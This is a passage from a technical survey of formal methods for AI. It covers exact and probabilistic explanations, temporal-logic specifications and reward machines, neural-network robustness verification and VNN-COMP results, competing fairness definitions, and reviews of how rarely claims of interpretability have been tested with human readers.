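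Some researchers combine the approaches by fitting a simple model that imitates the original near the case being explained, then computing an exact explanation of the simple model. The proof applies to the simple model, and Boumazouza and colleagues warn that the guarantee need not hold for the original. Marques-Silva wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet shown such explanations to be accurate enough. Researchers can, however, design a simplification that preserves the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a reduced version of a neural network, then gradually enlarges that version until the explanation is provably minimal for the original.

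An abductive explanation is faithful to the model's decisions but does not show how the model reaches them, so Barbiero and colleagues' objection to explanations made after the fact still applies when the explanation is exact.

### Length, impossible inputs and obscure features

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls the size of explanations one of the most visible limitations of the formal approach. For the large network that De Palma and colleagues studied, standard explanations of handwritten digits contained an average of 452 of each image's 784 pixels.

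One reply is to accept a small chance of error. A probabilistic explanation is a set X of features for which

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) ≥ δ

where δ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. If δ is 1 and every input has some chance of occurring, this is the ordinary guarantee. In the loan example, suppose we fix only the applicant's income. Of the four combinations of default and guarantor, three lead to approval, so {income} is a probabilistic explanation for any threshold up to 0.75.

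That figure assumes all four combinations are equally likely. If half of the bank's applicants with an income have defaulted and none has a guarantor, the true probability is 50%. Shorter explanations can also take a lot of computation to find. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-hard even for decision trees, and harder still for neural networks.

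Another objection is that the phrase "for every input" covers inputs that never occur, such as Marques-Silva's example of a winged elephant. An explanation may be unnecessarily long because it includes a feature only to rule out such a case. Adding known constraints to the formula fixes this. Suppose the bank lets people without an income apply only if they have a guarantor. For the original applicant, {no default} then forces approval by itself, because every applicant has either an income or a guarantor. This explanation is shorter, but it will puzzle a reader who doesn't know the bank's policy, and it fails if the bank makes exceptions.

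Usually nobody has written the constraints down. Marques-Silva reports that researchers have learned them from training data and obtained shorter abductive explanations. But a combination of feature values may be missing from the data only because it is rare, and the guarantee then does not cover an applicant who has it.

The features in an explanation may also mean little to a reader. An applicant understands "income", but a list of 452 pixels explains almost nothing. De Palma and colleagues call one such explanation too large to be meaningful. They find the pixels for which a decision-changing input has been confirmed more informative, because in their example these pixels show how the digit could turn into another one. *Beyond L₂* (2026) instead builds abductive explanations from the internal features of networks that compare an image with learned prototypes. These explanations help only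 if the prototypes correspond to something the reader recognizes, which is again the problem of grounding.

### Correct explanations that mislead

A proof that an explanation is correct does not show that anyone understands it. Ignatiev and colleagues treat interpretability as succinctness, and Boumazouza and colleagues consider a smaller explanation strictly better as long as it remains sufficient. These criteria measure properties of the explanation rather than how well a reader understands it.

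Even a two-feature explanation is easy to misread. Suppose the bank tells the applicant with a guarantor, "We approved your loan because you have an income and no default." This is a correct and minimal abductive explanation, but she may well conclude, wrongly, that she would have been refused without her income. Her guarantor would have been enough. The explanation gives a sufficient condition, but in ordinary English "because" often suggests a necessary one. A contrastive explanation would tell her what would have changed the decision, but the bank would have to know that this was her question.

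These explanations can expose serious faults to a reader who understands them. Marques-Silva describes a published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis. One of its abductive explanations shows that the tree diagnoses the disease in any patient over five years old who lives in a rural area, whatever their symptoms. A computer can prove that the tree behaves this way, but a person needs to know what meningitis is to recognize the behavior as a mistake.

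## Safety, robustness and fairness written as formulas

Engineers can state in advance the requirements that a model's every decision must meet. The most common are safety, robustness and fairness. Logic and probability theory can express all three, but each term has several exact definitions, which permit different behavior.

### A prohibition and an ordered instruction

McIlraith's instruction to help a person from a car to the sidewalk left out traffic. A prohibition fills the gap:

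G ¬traffic

Here "traffic" means that the person is in the path of a moving car. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, use the same form to tell a character in a Minecraft-like game to "always avoid zombies". The instruction itself puts five events in order:

F(open ∧ F(stand ∧ F(clear ∧ F(close ∧ F sidewalk))))

This formula means "eventually the robot opens the door, after that the person stands up, after that the person is clear of the door, after that the robot closes it, and after that the person reaches the sidewalk." This reading is accurate only if no two of these events happen in the same step.

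Logicians call the prohibition a safety property because, as with the vacuuming rule, nothing that happens after a violation can undo it. They call the ordered instruction a co-safety property because once it has been carried out, it counts as satisfied whatever happens later.

The ordered formula requires the five events in the right order but does not forbid extra ones, so a trace satisfies it even if the robot opens the door, shuts it on the person's leg, opens it again and then completes all five steps. An engineer who thinks of this case can add ¬close U clear, "no closing until the person is clear".

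### From a formula to a reward machine

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each step. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, so it cannot make the reward for reaching the sidewalk depend on whether the earlier steps came first, unless the current state shows whether they did.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward machine to supply the missing memory. A reward machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. One rule gives the next state for every combination of propositions, and another gives the reward. The propositions come from a labeling function, so any error in grounding carries over. For the two formulas above, the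 machine looks like this:

| State | Progress so far | Event that changes the state | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | none | open | u1 | 0 |
| u1 | door open | stand | u2 | 0 |
| u2 | person standing | clear | u3 | 0 |
| u3 | person clear of the door | close | u4 | 0 |
| u4 | door closed | sidewalk | done | 1 |
| u0 to u4 | any | traffic | failed | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. The machine starts in u0 and moves to u1 when the robot opens the door. If the robot then shuts the door on the person's leg, the machine stays in u1, so the injury doesn't reduce the robot's reward. Standing up, moving clear and closing the door take the machine to u4, still with no reward. Only the arrival at the sidewalk gives a reward, which is 1. A robot that abandons the person in the road in u3 gets the same reward, zero, as one that never left its dock.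 If the person reaches the sidewalk while the car door is still open, the machine is in u3 and gives no reward.

Camacho and colleagues generate such machines automatically. They translate each formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, then combine the automata and attach the rewards. The ordered instruction needs six states and the prohibition two, so the combination has at most twelve. Seven are enough here, because all failures can share one state. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, growing like 2^(2^n), but Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice.

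### How much risk a prohibition allows

Turning a formula into rewards requires decisions that the formula does not specify, such as what reward to give a violation. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the main paper on the method, gives an office robot a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for breaking a decoration on the way. *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides by Alechina and Logan, instead gives a violation a reward of −∞.

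The difference matters as soon as there is some risk. Agents usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.39 if it comes on the tenth step and 0.14 if it comes on the twentieth. Suppose one route to the sidewalk takes ten steps and has a 10% chance of putting the person in traffic, while another takes twenty steps and is safe. If failure earns a reward of 0, the dangerous route is worth 0.9 × 0.39 = 0.35 and the safe one 0.14, so the robot learns to take the dangerous one. A reward of −∞ for failure reverses the choice. But if every route carries some risk, however small, the robot does best by leaving the person in the car. The formula G ¬traffic separates good traces from bad ones, but it doesn't limit how likely a bad one is.

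According to Alechina and Logan, any optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) for such a machine satisfies the original formula on finite traces, if any policy can. The agent still has to find an optimal policy. On small problems, Q-learning, a standard method, is certain to find one eventually, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. That includes actions that lead into traffic, so this training should be done in a simulator. Large problems require a neural network in place of Q-learning's table of values, and the method is then no longer certain to find an optimal policy.

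### What reward machines gained in learning speed

An agent can use the structure of a reward machine to learn from experience that would otherwise be useless. Suppose the office robot enters the office before it has any coffee. It earns no reward, but the machine shows that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 if the robot had already picked up the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore let the agent learn from every step as if it had happened in each state of the machine. They call these additional examples counterfactual experiences.

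Their clearest result comes from a simulated running robot with six joints that had to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible in 1,000 time steps. By the end of training, agents with counterfactual experiences completed 9 laps on average over 20 runs. The same learning algorithm without them was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing. This baseline also received the state of the reward machine, so both agents had the memory it provides. The gain therefore came from using the machine's structure to learn.

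A third method learned a separate skill for each move between machine states. With it, the robot completed only about 6 laps, because it ran at full speed to each point and overshot. Separate skills did better than counterfactual experiences on another task, in which the robot had to pass a series of points and was rewarded only at the last. With separate skills, it reached the end in under 90 steps. With counterfactual experiences, it took about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, because practice at one stage taught it little about the others.

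Another technique, reward shaping, adds rewards along the way without changing which policies are best. In the coffee task, the shaped machine gives 0.1 for each step the robot spends holding the coffee, 1 for breaking a decoration and 2 for delivering the coffee. A robot that holds the coffee forever collects 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + ..., which also adds up to 1. Shaping has therefore raised the totals for holding, breaking and delivering by 1 each, from 0, 0 and 1, so the reward for breaking a decoration does not mean that the designers wanted it. In experiments by Camacho and colleagues, with 30 runs in each of three simulated worlds, shaping sped up learning in two but did not help in the third, the only one that used neural networks.

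### Local robustness

A safety formula usually describes a system's behavior over time. Robustness formulas are often about a single decision and ask whether a small change in the input could alter it. A classifier κ is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

for every input x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then κ(x′) = κ(x)

This resembles an abductive explanation, which fixes some features and lets the others take any value. Local robustness lets all the features vary, but only a little.

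For a linear classifier, the check takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a bank approves a loan if 3 × income − 4 × debt is above 0, with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 scores 12 − 4 = 8. If each amount may change by up to ε, the worst case is that income falls by ε and debt rises by ε, which lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The decision is therefore robust for every ε below 8/7, or about $11,400. At ε = 1.2, an income of 2.8 and a debt of 2.2 form a counterexample, with a score of −0.4.

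The answer depends on how the bank measures distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest point at which the decision could change is 8/√(3² + 4²) = 1.6 away, so the same applicant is robust at ε = 1.2. The right measure depends on the kind of error. The earlier measure suits errors that can affect both amounts fully at once, while straight-line distance allows less error in one amount when there is more in the other.

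Local robustness also does not guarantee correctness. For example, a model that approves everybody is robust at every distance. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a model classifies both correctly and with proven robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. When trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value, the network classified 83.5% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. The same design trained for changes of 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%, so somebody has to decide whether the wider protection is worth the additional mistakes.

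### How large a network verifiers can handle

Checking a neural network takes a longer calculation. A verifier typically computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for the whole region around an input, as Boumazouza and colleagues do. If the bounds are too loose to rule out every other class, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, while also searching for a counterexample.

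An annual competition runs such tools on equal-cost hardware with fixed time limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list tasks on networks with as few as 100 parameters and as many as 68 million in the main track, and one network of 138 million in a second track. The 2026 networks covered the same range. The best tools in 2026 achieved the following on three sets of tasks, where "solved" means that a tool either proved the property or found a counterexample:

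| Networks in 2026 | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The networks for road images are the largest in the table, but only five numbers vary: a distance and four values that describe the surroundings. In the photographs, every color value of every pixel can change. The team behind the winning tool proposed the photograph tasks and removed the easiest photographs beforehand. Each task had a limit of 100 seconds. The winner also solved 38 tasks in a new set of 60, of which 36 were chosen because a leading tool had failed to solve them or had taken more than 100 seconds. Large language models, with many billions of parameters,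 are far larger than the networks in the competition.

AI is already helping to build these tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up among 13 entries in the main track, was written in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

The competition also shows that exact statements need exact conventions. The first version of its specification language, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar. A newcomer could still misread the results. The specifications describe counterexamples, so "unsatisfiable" is the good answer and means that no counterexample exists.

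Verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once in more than 3,000 tasks. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers analyze networks as if they used exact real numbers, while computers run them with limited precision. When an input is very close to the boundary between two classes, different software can classify it differently. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that others can check.

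### Whether ε covers the changes people care about

The choice of ε often depends more on what a verifier can handle than on what a user fears. One set of competition tasks for cameras on indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimeter, far less than a robot's owner would expect "robust to camera motion" to mean. Wing notes in *Trustworthy AI* that graffiti on a stop sign can fool a classifier. Graffiti changes a few pixels a great deal, so a proof about tiny changes to every pixel does not cover it. Wing would prefer proofs about changes that make sense for the task, such as rotating or darkening an image.

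What counts as a small change is even less obvious for text. One approach in the competition starts from a sentence, such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot. Software generates rewordings of it, and a language model turns each into a list of numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the lists. The proof covers every rewording whose list falls in the box, but a rewording that the software did not generate may lie outside it. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

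### The STL robustness score

Signal temporal logic calculates a formula's robustness score, the margin computed earlier for the bath water, from the scores of the formula's parts. For "x is at most c" the score is c − x, and for "x is at least c" it is x − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score in the time interval and "eventually" the highest.

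Suppose the robot must walk the person at no more than 1 meter per second for four seconds, and must bring them within half a meter of the sidewalk at some point in that time:

G[0,4] (speed ≤ 1) ∧ F[0,4] (distance ≤ 0.5)

| Second | Speed | 1 − speed | Distance | 0.5 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.45 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
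| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The lowest speed margin is 0.1 and the highest distance margin is 0.4, so the whole formula scores 0.1. If every reading is off by less than 0.1, the walk still satisfies the formula at these five moments. Unlike a yes-or-no result, the score also lets a planner choose whichever of two acceptable walks has more room for error.

But the score compares meters per second with meters. If the engineer states the speed limit in kilometers per hour, the speed margin and the score both become 0.36, although the walk is the same. The score also reflects only the worst moment, so a robot that hurries the person for one second gets the same score as one that hurries them at that speed the whole way. The second walk may be much worse for a frail passenger, and an engineer who cares about this has to write a different formula.

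### Three definitions of fairness

Fairness has even more competing definitions. *Trustworthy AI* names three and notes that some are incompatible with each other. Let Ŷ = 1 if a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, Y = 1 if the defendant does reoffend, and A be the defendant's group.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

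Equal error rates, also known as equalized odds, require the model to be wrong equally often about people with the same outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. It requires similar people to get similar predictions. If p(x) is the predicted probability for a person x, and d is a measure of how different two people are, then

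|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′), for all x and x′

Each definition misses something. A court could satisfy demographic parity by carefully assessing one group and flagging people in the other at random. Whether error rates are equal depends on what the court records as reoffending. If it records arrests, and the police watch one neighborhood more closely, the measured error rates can be equal even though the true rates differ.

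Whether a rule list is individually fair depends on the choice of d, the measure of how different two people are. The published rule list for predicting reoffending gives "yes" for a 20-year-old man with no prior offenses and "no" for a 21-year-old man with none. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the list is fair only if d is at least 1 for these two men. That is the largest possible difference between two predictions, and the men are only a year apart in age. The choice of d also determines whether sex may affect a prediction. The list gives "no" for a 20-year-old woman with no priors, so it is unfair if d ignores sex.

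An auditor can check the two group definitions on past cases by counting, but checking them on future cases also requires assumptions about who will come before the court. Suppose a model flags everyone with more than three prior offenses. If 30% of each group has that many, the model satisfies demographic parity. In another city, where the shares are 40% and 20%, the same model violates it. This is why Wing wants what engineers prove to include a description of the data, and asks for models that are fair on all populations "similar" to the one they were trained on, which requires a definition of "similar".

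### Why the definitions conflict

A court might reasonably ask for three things: that a flag be equally reliable in both groups, that the model miss equally few reoffenders in both, and that it wrongly flag equally few other people in both. It usually cannot have them all. Precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the model does not flag. Suppose that the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A reoffends and only a quarter of group B:

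| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffend and are flagged (80% of these) | 400 | 200 |
| All flagged people, at a precision of 0.8 | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 100 | 50 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 50/750 ≈ 6.7% |

A person who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. No better algorithm can avoid this while the other numbers stay the same, because they determine the false-positive rate. If r is the share of a group that reoffends, then

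false-positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the rates can be equal only if r is also the same or one of those factors is zero. One of them is zero if the model never flags anyone wrongly or misses every reoffender.

The court can give up equal precision instead. If it leaves the miss rates unchanged and lowers group A's false-positive rate to 6.7%, group A has 33 false alarms, and its precision rises to 400/433, or 92%. A flag is then stronger evidence against a member of group A than against a member of group B. If the court instead raises group B's false-positive rate to 20%, group B has 150 false alarms, and its precision falls to 57%.

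Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy. A perfect model would flag 50% of group A and 25% of group B. To flag 37.5% of each group, a model would have to miss at least 125 reoffenders in group A and wrongly flag at least 125 people in group B.

### Fairness that depends on past decisions

Some decisions can be fair only as part of a series. Suppose a robot can help only one of two residents each morning. To be fair, it has to take into account whom it helped before. Klassen, one of the inventors of reward machines, has worked on how to evaluate fairness over time.

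The LTL formula GF ana ∧ GF ben expresses fairness between two residents by requiring that the robot help each of them again and again, without end. This requirement is weak, because a robot can satisfy it while helping Ben only once a year. A stronger requirement is that the number of mornings on which the robot has helped Ana and the number on which it has helped Ben never differ by more than one.

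A reward machine can enforce the stronger rule with four states: "equal", "Ana one ahead", "Ben one ahead" and "failed". If the robot helps Ana while she is one ahead, the machine moves to "failed". The machine tracks only the difference between the totals. It could not enforce a rule that requires equal totals only at the end, because the difference could grow without limit along the way and, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, a machine with finitely many states cannot keep such a count. Alechina and Logan describe newer versions with counters that can.

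The exact rule fails when Ana leaves for a week. The robot may help Ben once or twice and must then refuse him until she returns, which benefits neither of them. The household could stop counting while someone is away, or reset the count every Monday. Ana would be treated differently under each rule when she returns, and the residents must choose between them.

A court that compares the formulas can see that equal precision and equal false-positive rates are different requirements, but it has to choose between them on other grounds. It also has to read the formulas correctly, and they look very similar. Pr(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1) is the share of flagged people who do not reoffend, while Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the model flags. In group A both are 20%, so a judge who confused them would not notice the mistake. In group B the first is still 20%, but the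 second is 6.7%.

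## Surveys of how often claims of readability were tested

Researchers can measure how often people confuse such formulas by showing them some and asking what they mean. Few papers that call a formal language or an explanation "interpretable" report such a test. Published estimates put the share between zero and about a third, and they differ largely because reviewers counted different sets of papers.

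### Papers that call temporal logic interpretable

In the paper that contains their capture-the-flag experiment, Siu and colleagues also examined how other researchers had supported the claim that people can interpret temporal logic. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2012 to 2022 using this query:

```
(interpretable OR explainable OR transparency) "temporal logic"
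```

The search returned 38 papers, 25 of which claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues scored these 25 using a method from an earlier review of explainable AI by Miller and colleagues. A paper earned one point if it cited social-science research showing that its way of making specifications interpretable suits human readers, and two if it also built that research into its algorithm. It earned a separate point for testing if people other than its authors had interpreted the specifications its method produced.

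Three papers cited relevant research, and none built it into an algorithm. None of the 25 had tested its specifications on outside readers.

According to Siu and colleagues, researchers in this field seem to call a specification interpretable if most or all of its numbers have a stated meaning and, sometimes, if it is not too long. A formula meets this standard better than a neural network, whose internal numbers mostly have no stated meaning. Researchers also tend to translate their formulas into English by hand in their papers, so readers can follow the argument without interpreting the notation. In their review, Siu and colleagues found only one explicit attempt to make learned specifications more interpretable, a method for producing shorter ones, and its developers gave no evidence that shorter specifications were easier to understand.

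The review found that researchers who claimed readability had not tested it, which leaves open whether readers would have failed such a test. Other researchers had tested readers of temporal logic. Greenman and colleagues, for example, did so to study misunderstandings rather than to propose a method.

Twenty-five papers are also a small sample. Even if 11% of all such papers had tested readers, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The search terms leave out words such as "readable" and "intuitive", which researchers use to make the same claim.

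### Where the figure of 0.7% comes from

Siu also took part in a much larger count. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, spent three months working with a professional librarian on searches of Scopus, another database of publications. They narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Papers | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
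| Title or abstract contains terms for explainable AI | 18,254 | 100% |
| It also contains terms for human evaluation | 253 | 1.4% |
| On topic | 237 | 1.3% |
| Includes a study with people | 128 | 0.7% |

Three people scored each paper in the final set. The weak point is the step from 18,254 papers to 253, which relied on keywords alone. To pass it, a title or abstract had to contain "human", "user" or "end-user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so an abstract that says "we conducted a user study with 40 nurses" would fail unless it also contained one of the listed phrases. An abstract that says "twelve radiologists compared the explanations" would fail in the same way, as would any paper that describes its experiment only in the main text.

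The remaining 18,001 papers were counted as having no human study, although nobody had read them to check. If one in ten of them did include such a study, the true share would be 10.6%. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but say that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. There is evidence that the error is large. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025), which calls for better user studies, analyzes 607 explainable-AI papers that include user studies, nearly five times as many as the 128. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%.

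The denominator is also a problem, because a paper can mention explainable AI in its abstract without proposing an explanation for anyone to read. Some scientists, for example, use explanation tools to look for patterns in their own data. Suh and colleagues agree that such work may not need a broader test with people, but expect it to be a small minority.

Dividing the same 128 papers by the 237 on-topic ones gives 54%, which is misleading in the other direction because the search selected those 237 for mentioning human evaluation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where both teams work, reports that half the papers claiming human-interpretable methods did not validate them with people. That proportion applies only to papers that passed the second filter, which looked for terms about evaluation rather than claims of interpretability. The 109 papers in this group without a human study matched for other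 reasons, such as using human feedback to train a model or comparing a model's output with labels that people had supplied earlier.

### Reviews that report higher shares

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers on explainable AI from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and analyzed the 312 that introduced a new explanation method. Of these, 22% included a user study, and 33% offered only examples that looked reasonable. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the field where the explanations would be used, so about 5% of the methods had been tested on these experts.

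*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reviews 117 papers on explanations that describe how a case would have to differ to get another decision. Of these papers, 36 (31%) included a user study. Many of these studies compared having an explanation with having none, without testing the particular method. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested that method on people, and only 7 compared it with another method.

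The most recent review appears in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for clearer foundations in explainability research. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences. It classified 11% of the papers as claiming to have run a user study. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Since there were 20 different questions, probably only one or two of those answers concerned user studies. If the model wrongly classified 5% of the 617 papers as claiming a user study, almost half of the papers it counted would be errors. It may also have missed some papers that did claim one.

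| Papers counted | Share with a human study |
|---|---|
| 25 that call temporal logic interpretable | 0% |
| 18,254 that match terms for explainable AI | 0.7% |
| 617 on explainability at machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| 312 that introduce an explanation method | 22% |
| 117 on counterfactual explanations | 31% |

Part of the gap between 11% and 22% may come from the choice of conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same procedure to smaller sets of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference, and found shares of about 19% and 20%. They also note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they did not include.

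The best estimate of how often papers that propose explanation methods include user studies is probably 22%, because Nauta and colleagues counted only such papers and did not rely on a keyword to detect the studies. If papers on temporal logic included user studies at that rate, only about one in 500 random samples of 25 papers would contain none. Researchers who call temporal logic interpretable therefore seem to test that claim less often than researchers who propose other kinds of explanation.

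### Why researchers skip the test, and what some tests measure

Nauta and colleagues found papers that left out an evaluation because the model was "inherently interpretable", and Suh and colleagues found the same argument. This common justification applies directly to formal languages, but it assumes what a test with readers would have to establish.

Nauta and colleagues report a better objection to user studies, which is that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, even when these misdescribe the model. If a bank's model relies on an absurd pattern, an accurate explanation will look wrong to a sensible reader. User studies are therefore a poor way to test whether an explanation is faithful, though they can show whether people can use it.

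A paper can also count as tested with very little evidence. Of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not say how many people took part. Some had only two or three experts, and many recruited college students although the intended users were doctors or pilots. Many simply asked participants whether an explanation was "explainable", or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. Answering "yes" does not show that a participant could use the explanation to predict a decision or find a mistake. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies they analyzed were not reproducible and did not discuss their limitations.

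### What practitioners say holds them back

People who work with formal languages can say what they find difficult. Most surveys of them concern formal methods in general, the mathematical techniques for specifying, developing and verifying systems. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 prominent experts to take part, and 130 did. Asked what limits wider use in industry, they most often chose these obstacles:

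| Obstacle | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are poorly integrated into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| The learning curve is steep | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |

The list of 17 obstacles did not include notation. A steep learning curve could come from unfamiliar symbols, the mathematics behind them or awkward software, and the answers do not distinguish between these causes.

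In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) gathered 216 survey responses over 19 months, mostly through online groups for specialists. Respondents rated the difficulty of seven obstacles. They most often called scalability, the ability to handle large and varied systems, tough, followed by skills and education. One item covered both notation and tools ("useful notations and trustworthy tools"). People who planned to use formal methods less in future gave this item their highest difficulty rating, but their complaint could be about either.

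Gleirscher and Marmsoler infer from the pattern of answers that respondents found formal methods useful but hard to use. They suggest that conceptual difficulties contribute to this at least as much as deficient tools do.

In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who prove that programs meet their specifications, and analyzed 29 of the interviews. Nineteen said the work takes a lot of expertise, 13 described the tools as immature and 12 mentioned a steep learning curve. Seven said requirements are difficult to express formally. One described the bottleneck as getting an intention out of someone's head and into words or formulas. The counts include only people who raised a point in an open conversation, so the 17 who didn't mention the learning curve may still have found it steep.

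Several interviewees discussed validating specifications. One way is to read the specification through, but one interviewee warned that "specifications are harder to understand than the code". This is one person's view, but it is striking from a specialist, since more than half of the group help develop the tools they use. Fifteen of the 29 found it hard to communicate with people outside the field. A common remedy was to show them a concrete example or counterexample instead of the formal result.

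Two reports from industry describe similar difficulties. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) surveyed 41 participants at the engineering company Bosch, about half of them system or safety engineers. Most said that finding and understanding inconsistencies between formal specifications was difficult and time-consuming, even though most of them used model checkers. How difficult they found it depended on their experience with formal methods. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026), from a US defense program to make such tools usable without intensive training, repeats the leading obstacles from the 2020 expert survey. It adds that different tools use different terms, which makes their results hard to compare.

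The surveys from before 2021 predate language models that can write proofs, so their rankings of cost and effort may be out of date. Eight of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed looked to AI for help with writing specifications and proofs.

Researchers who build explanations report a similar difficulty. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Four had run a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed nine people who used only inherently interpretable models, a category that includes rule lists. All nine said the models had helped them moderately or significantly, but three also had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

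Nearly all the people in these surveys chose to work with formal methods or explanations. The surveys don't include robot owners or loan applicants, who might have to rely on a formal statement without any training. They also record only the difficulties that people notice. An engineer who reads "until" in its English sense, and never learns that the formula means something else, would report no difficulty.

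## Experiments on reading and writing temporal logic

Experiments can detect errors that people do not notice themselves making, because the researchers know the right answer in advance. With a formal language, a computer can often supply that answer by checking a trace against a formula, or one formula against another. Researchers have run such tests since the 1990s, mostly on students and software engineers. On the whole, participants read short formulas fairly well but made many more mistakes writing them.

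### "If ... then" in Z

The early experiments used Z, a specification language that describes a system's states and operations with logic and set theory. Z has no operator for "until", but its "if ... then" works like LTL's. In *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) tested whether the mistakes psychologists found in everyday reasoning also occur when the logic is written in symbols, and their results suggest that many do. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* reports the same for statements with "all" and "some", even among computing scientists trained in both logic and Z.

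More detailed results come from Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, who ran four experiments with 120 people. On average these people had used Z for 4.6 years, and 110 of them had studied formal logic. In the experiment on "if ... then", 40 people answered multiple-choice questions. One concerned a nuclear reactor with the rule

coolertemp > Maxtemp → ¬(status = Ok)

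The question was what follows about the temperature, given that the status is not Ok. The right answer is "nothing", because the status may be bad for some other reason, but it is tempting to answer that the cooler is too hot.

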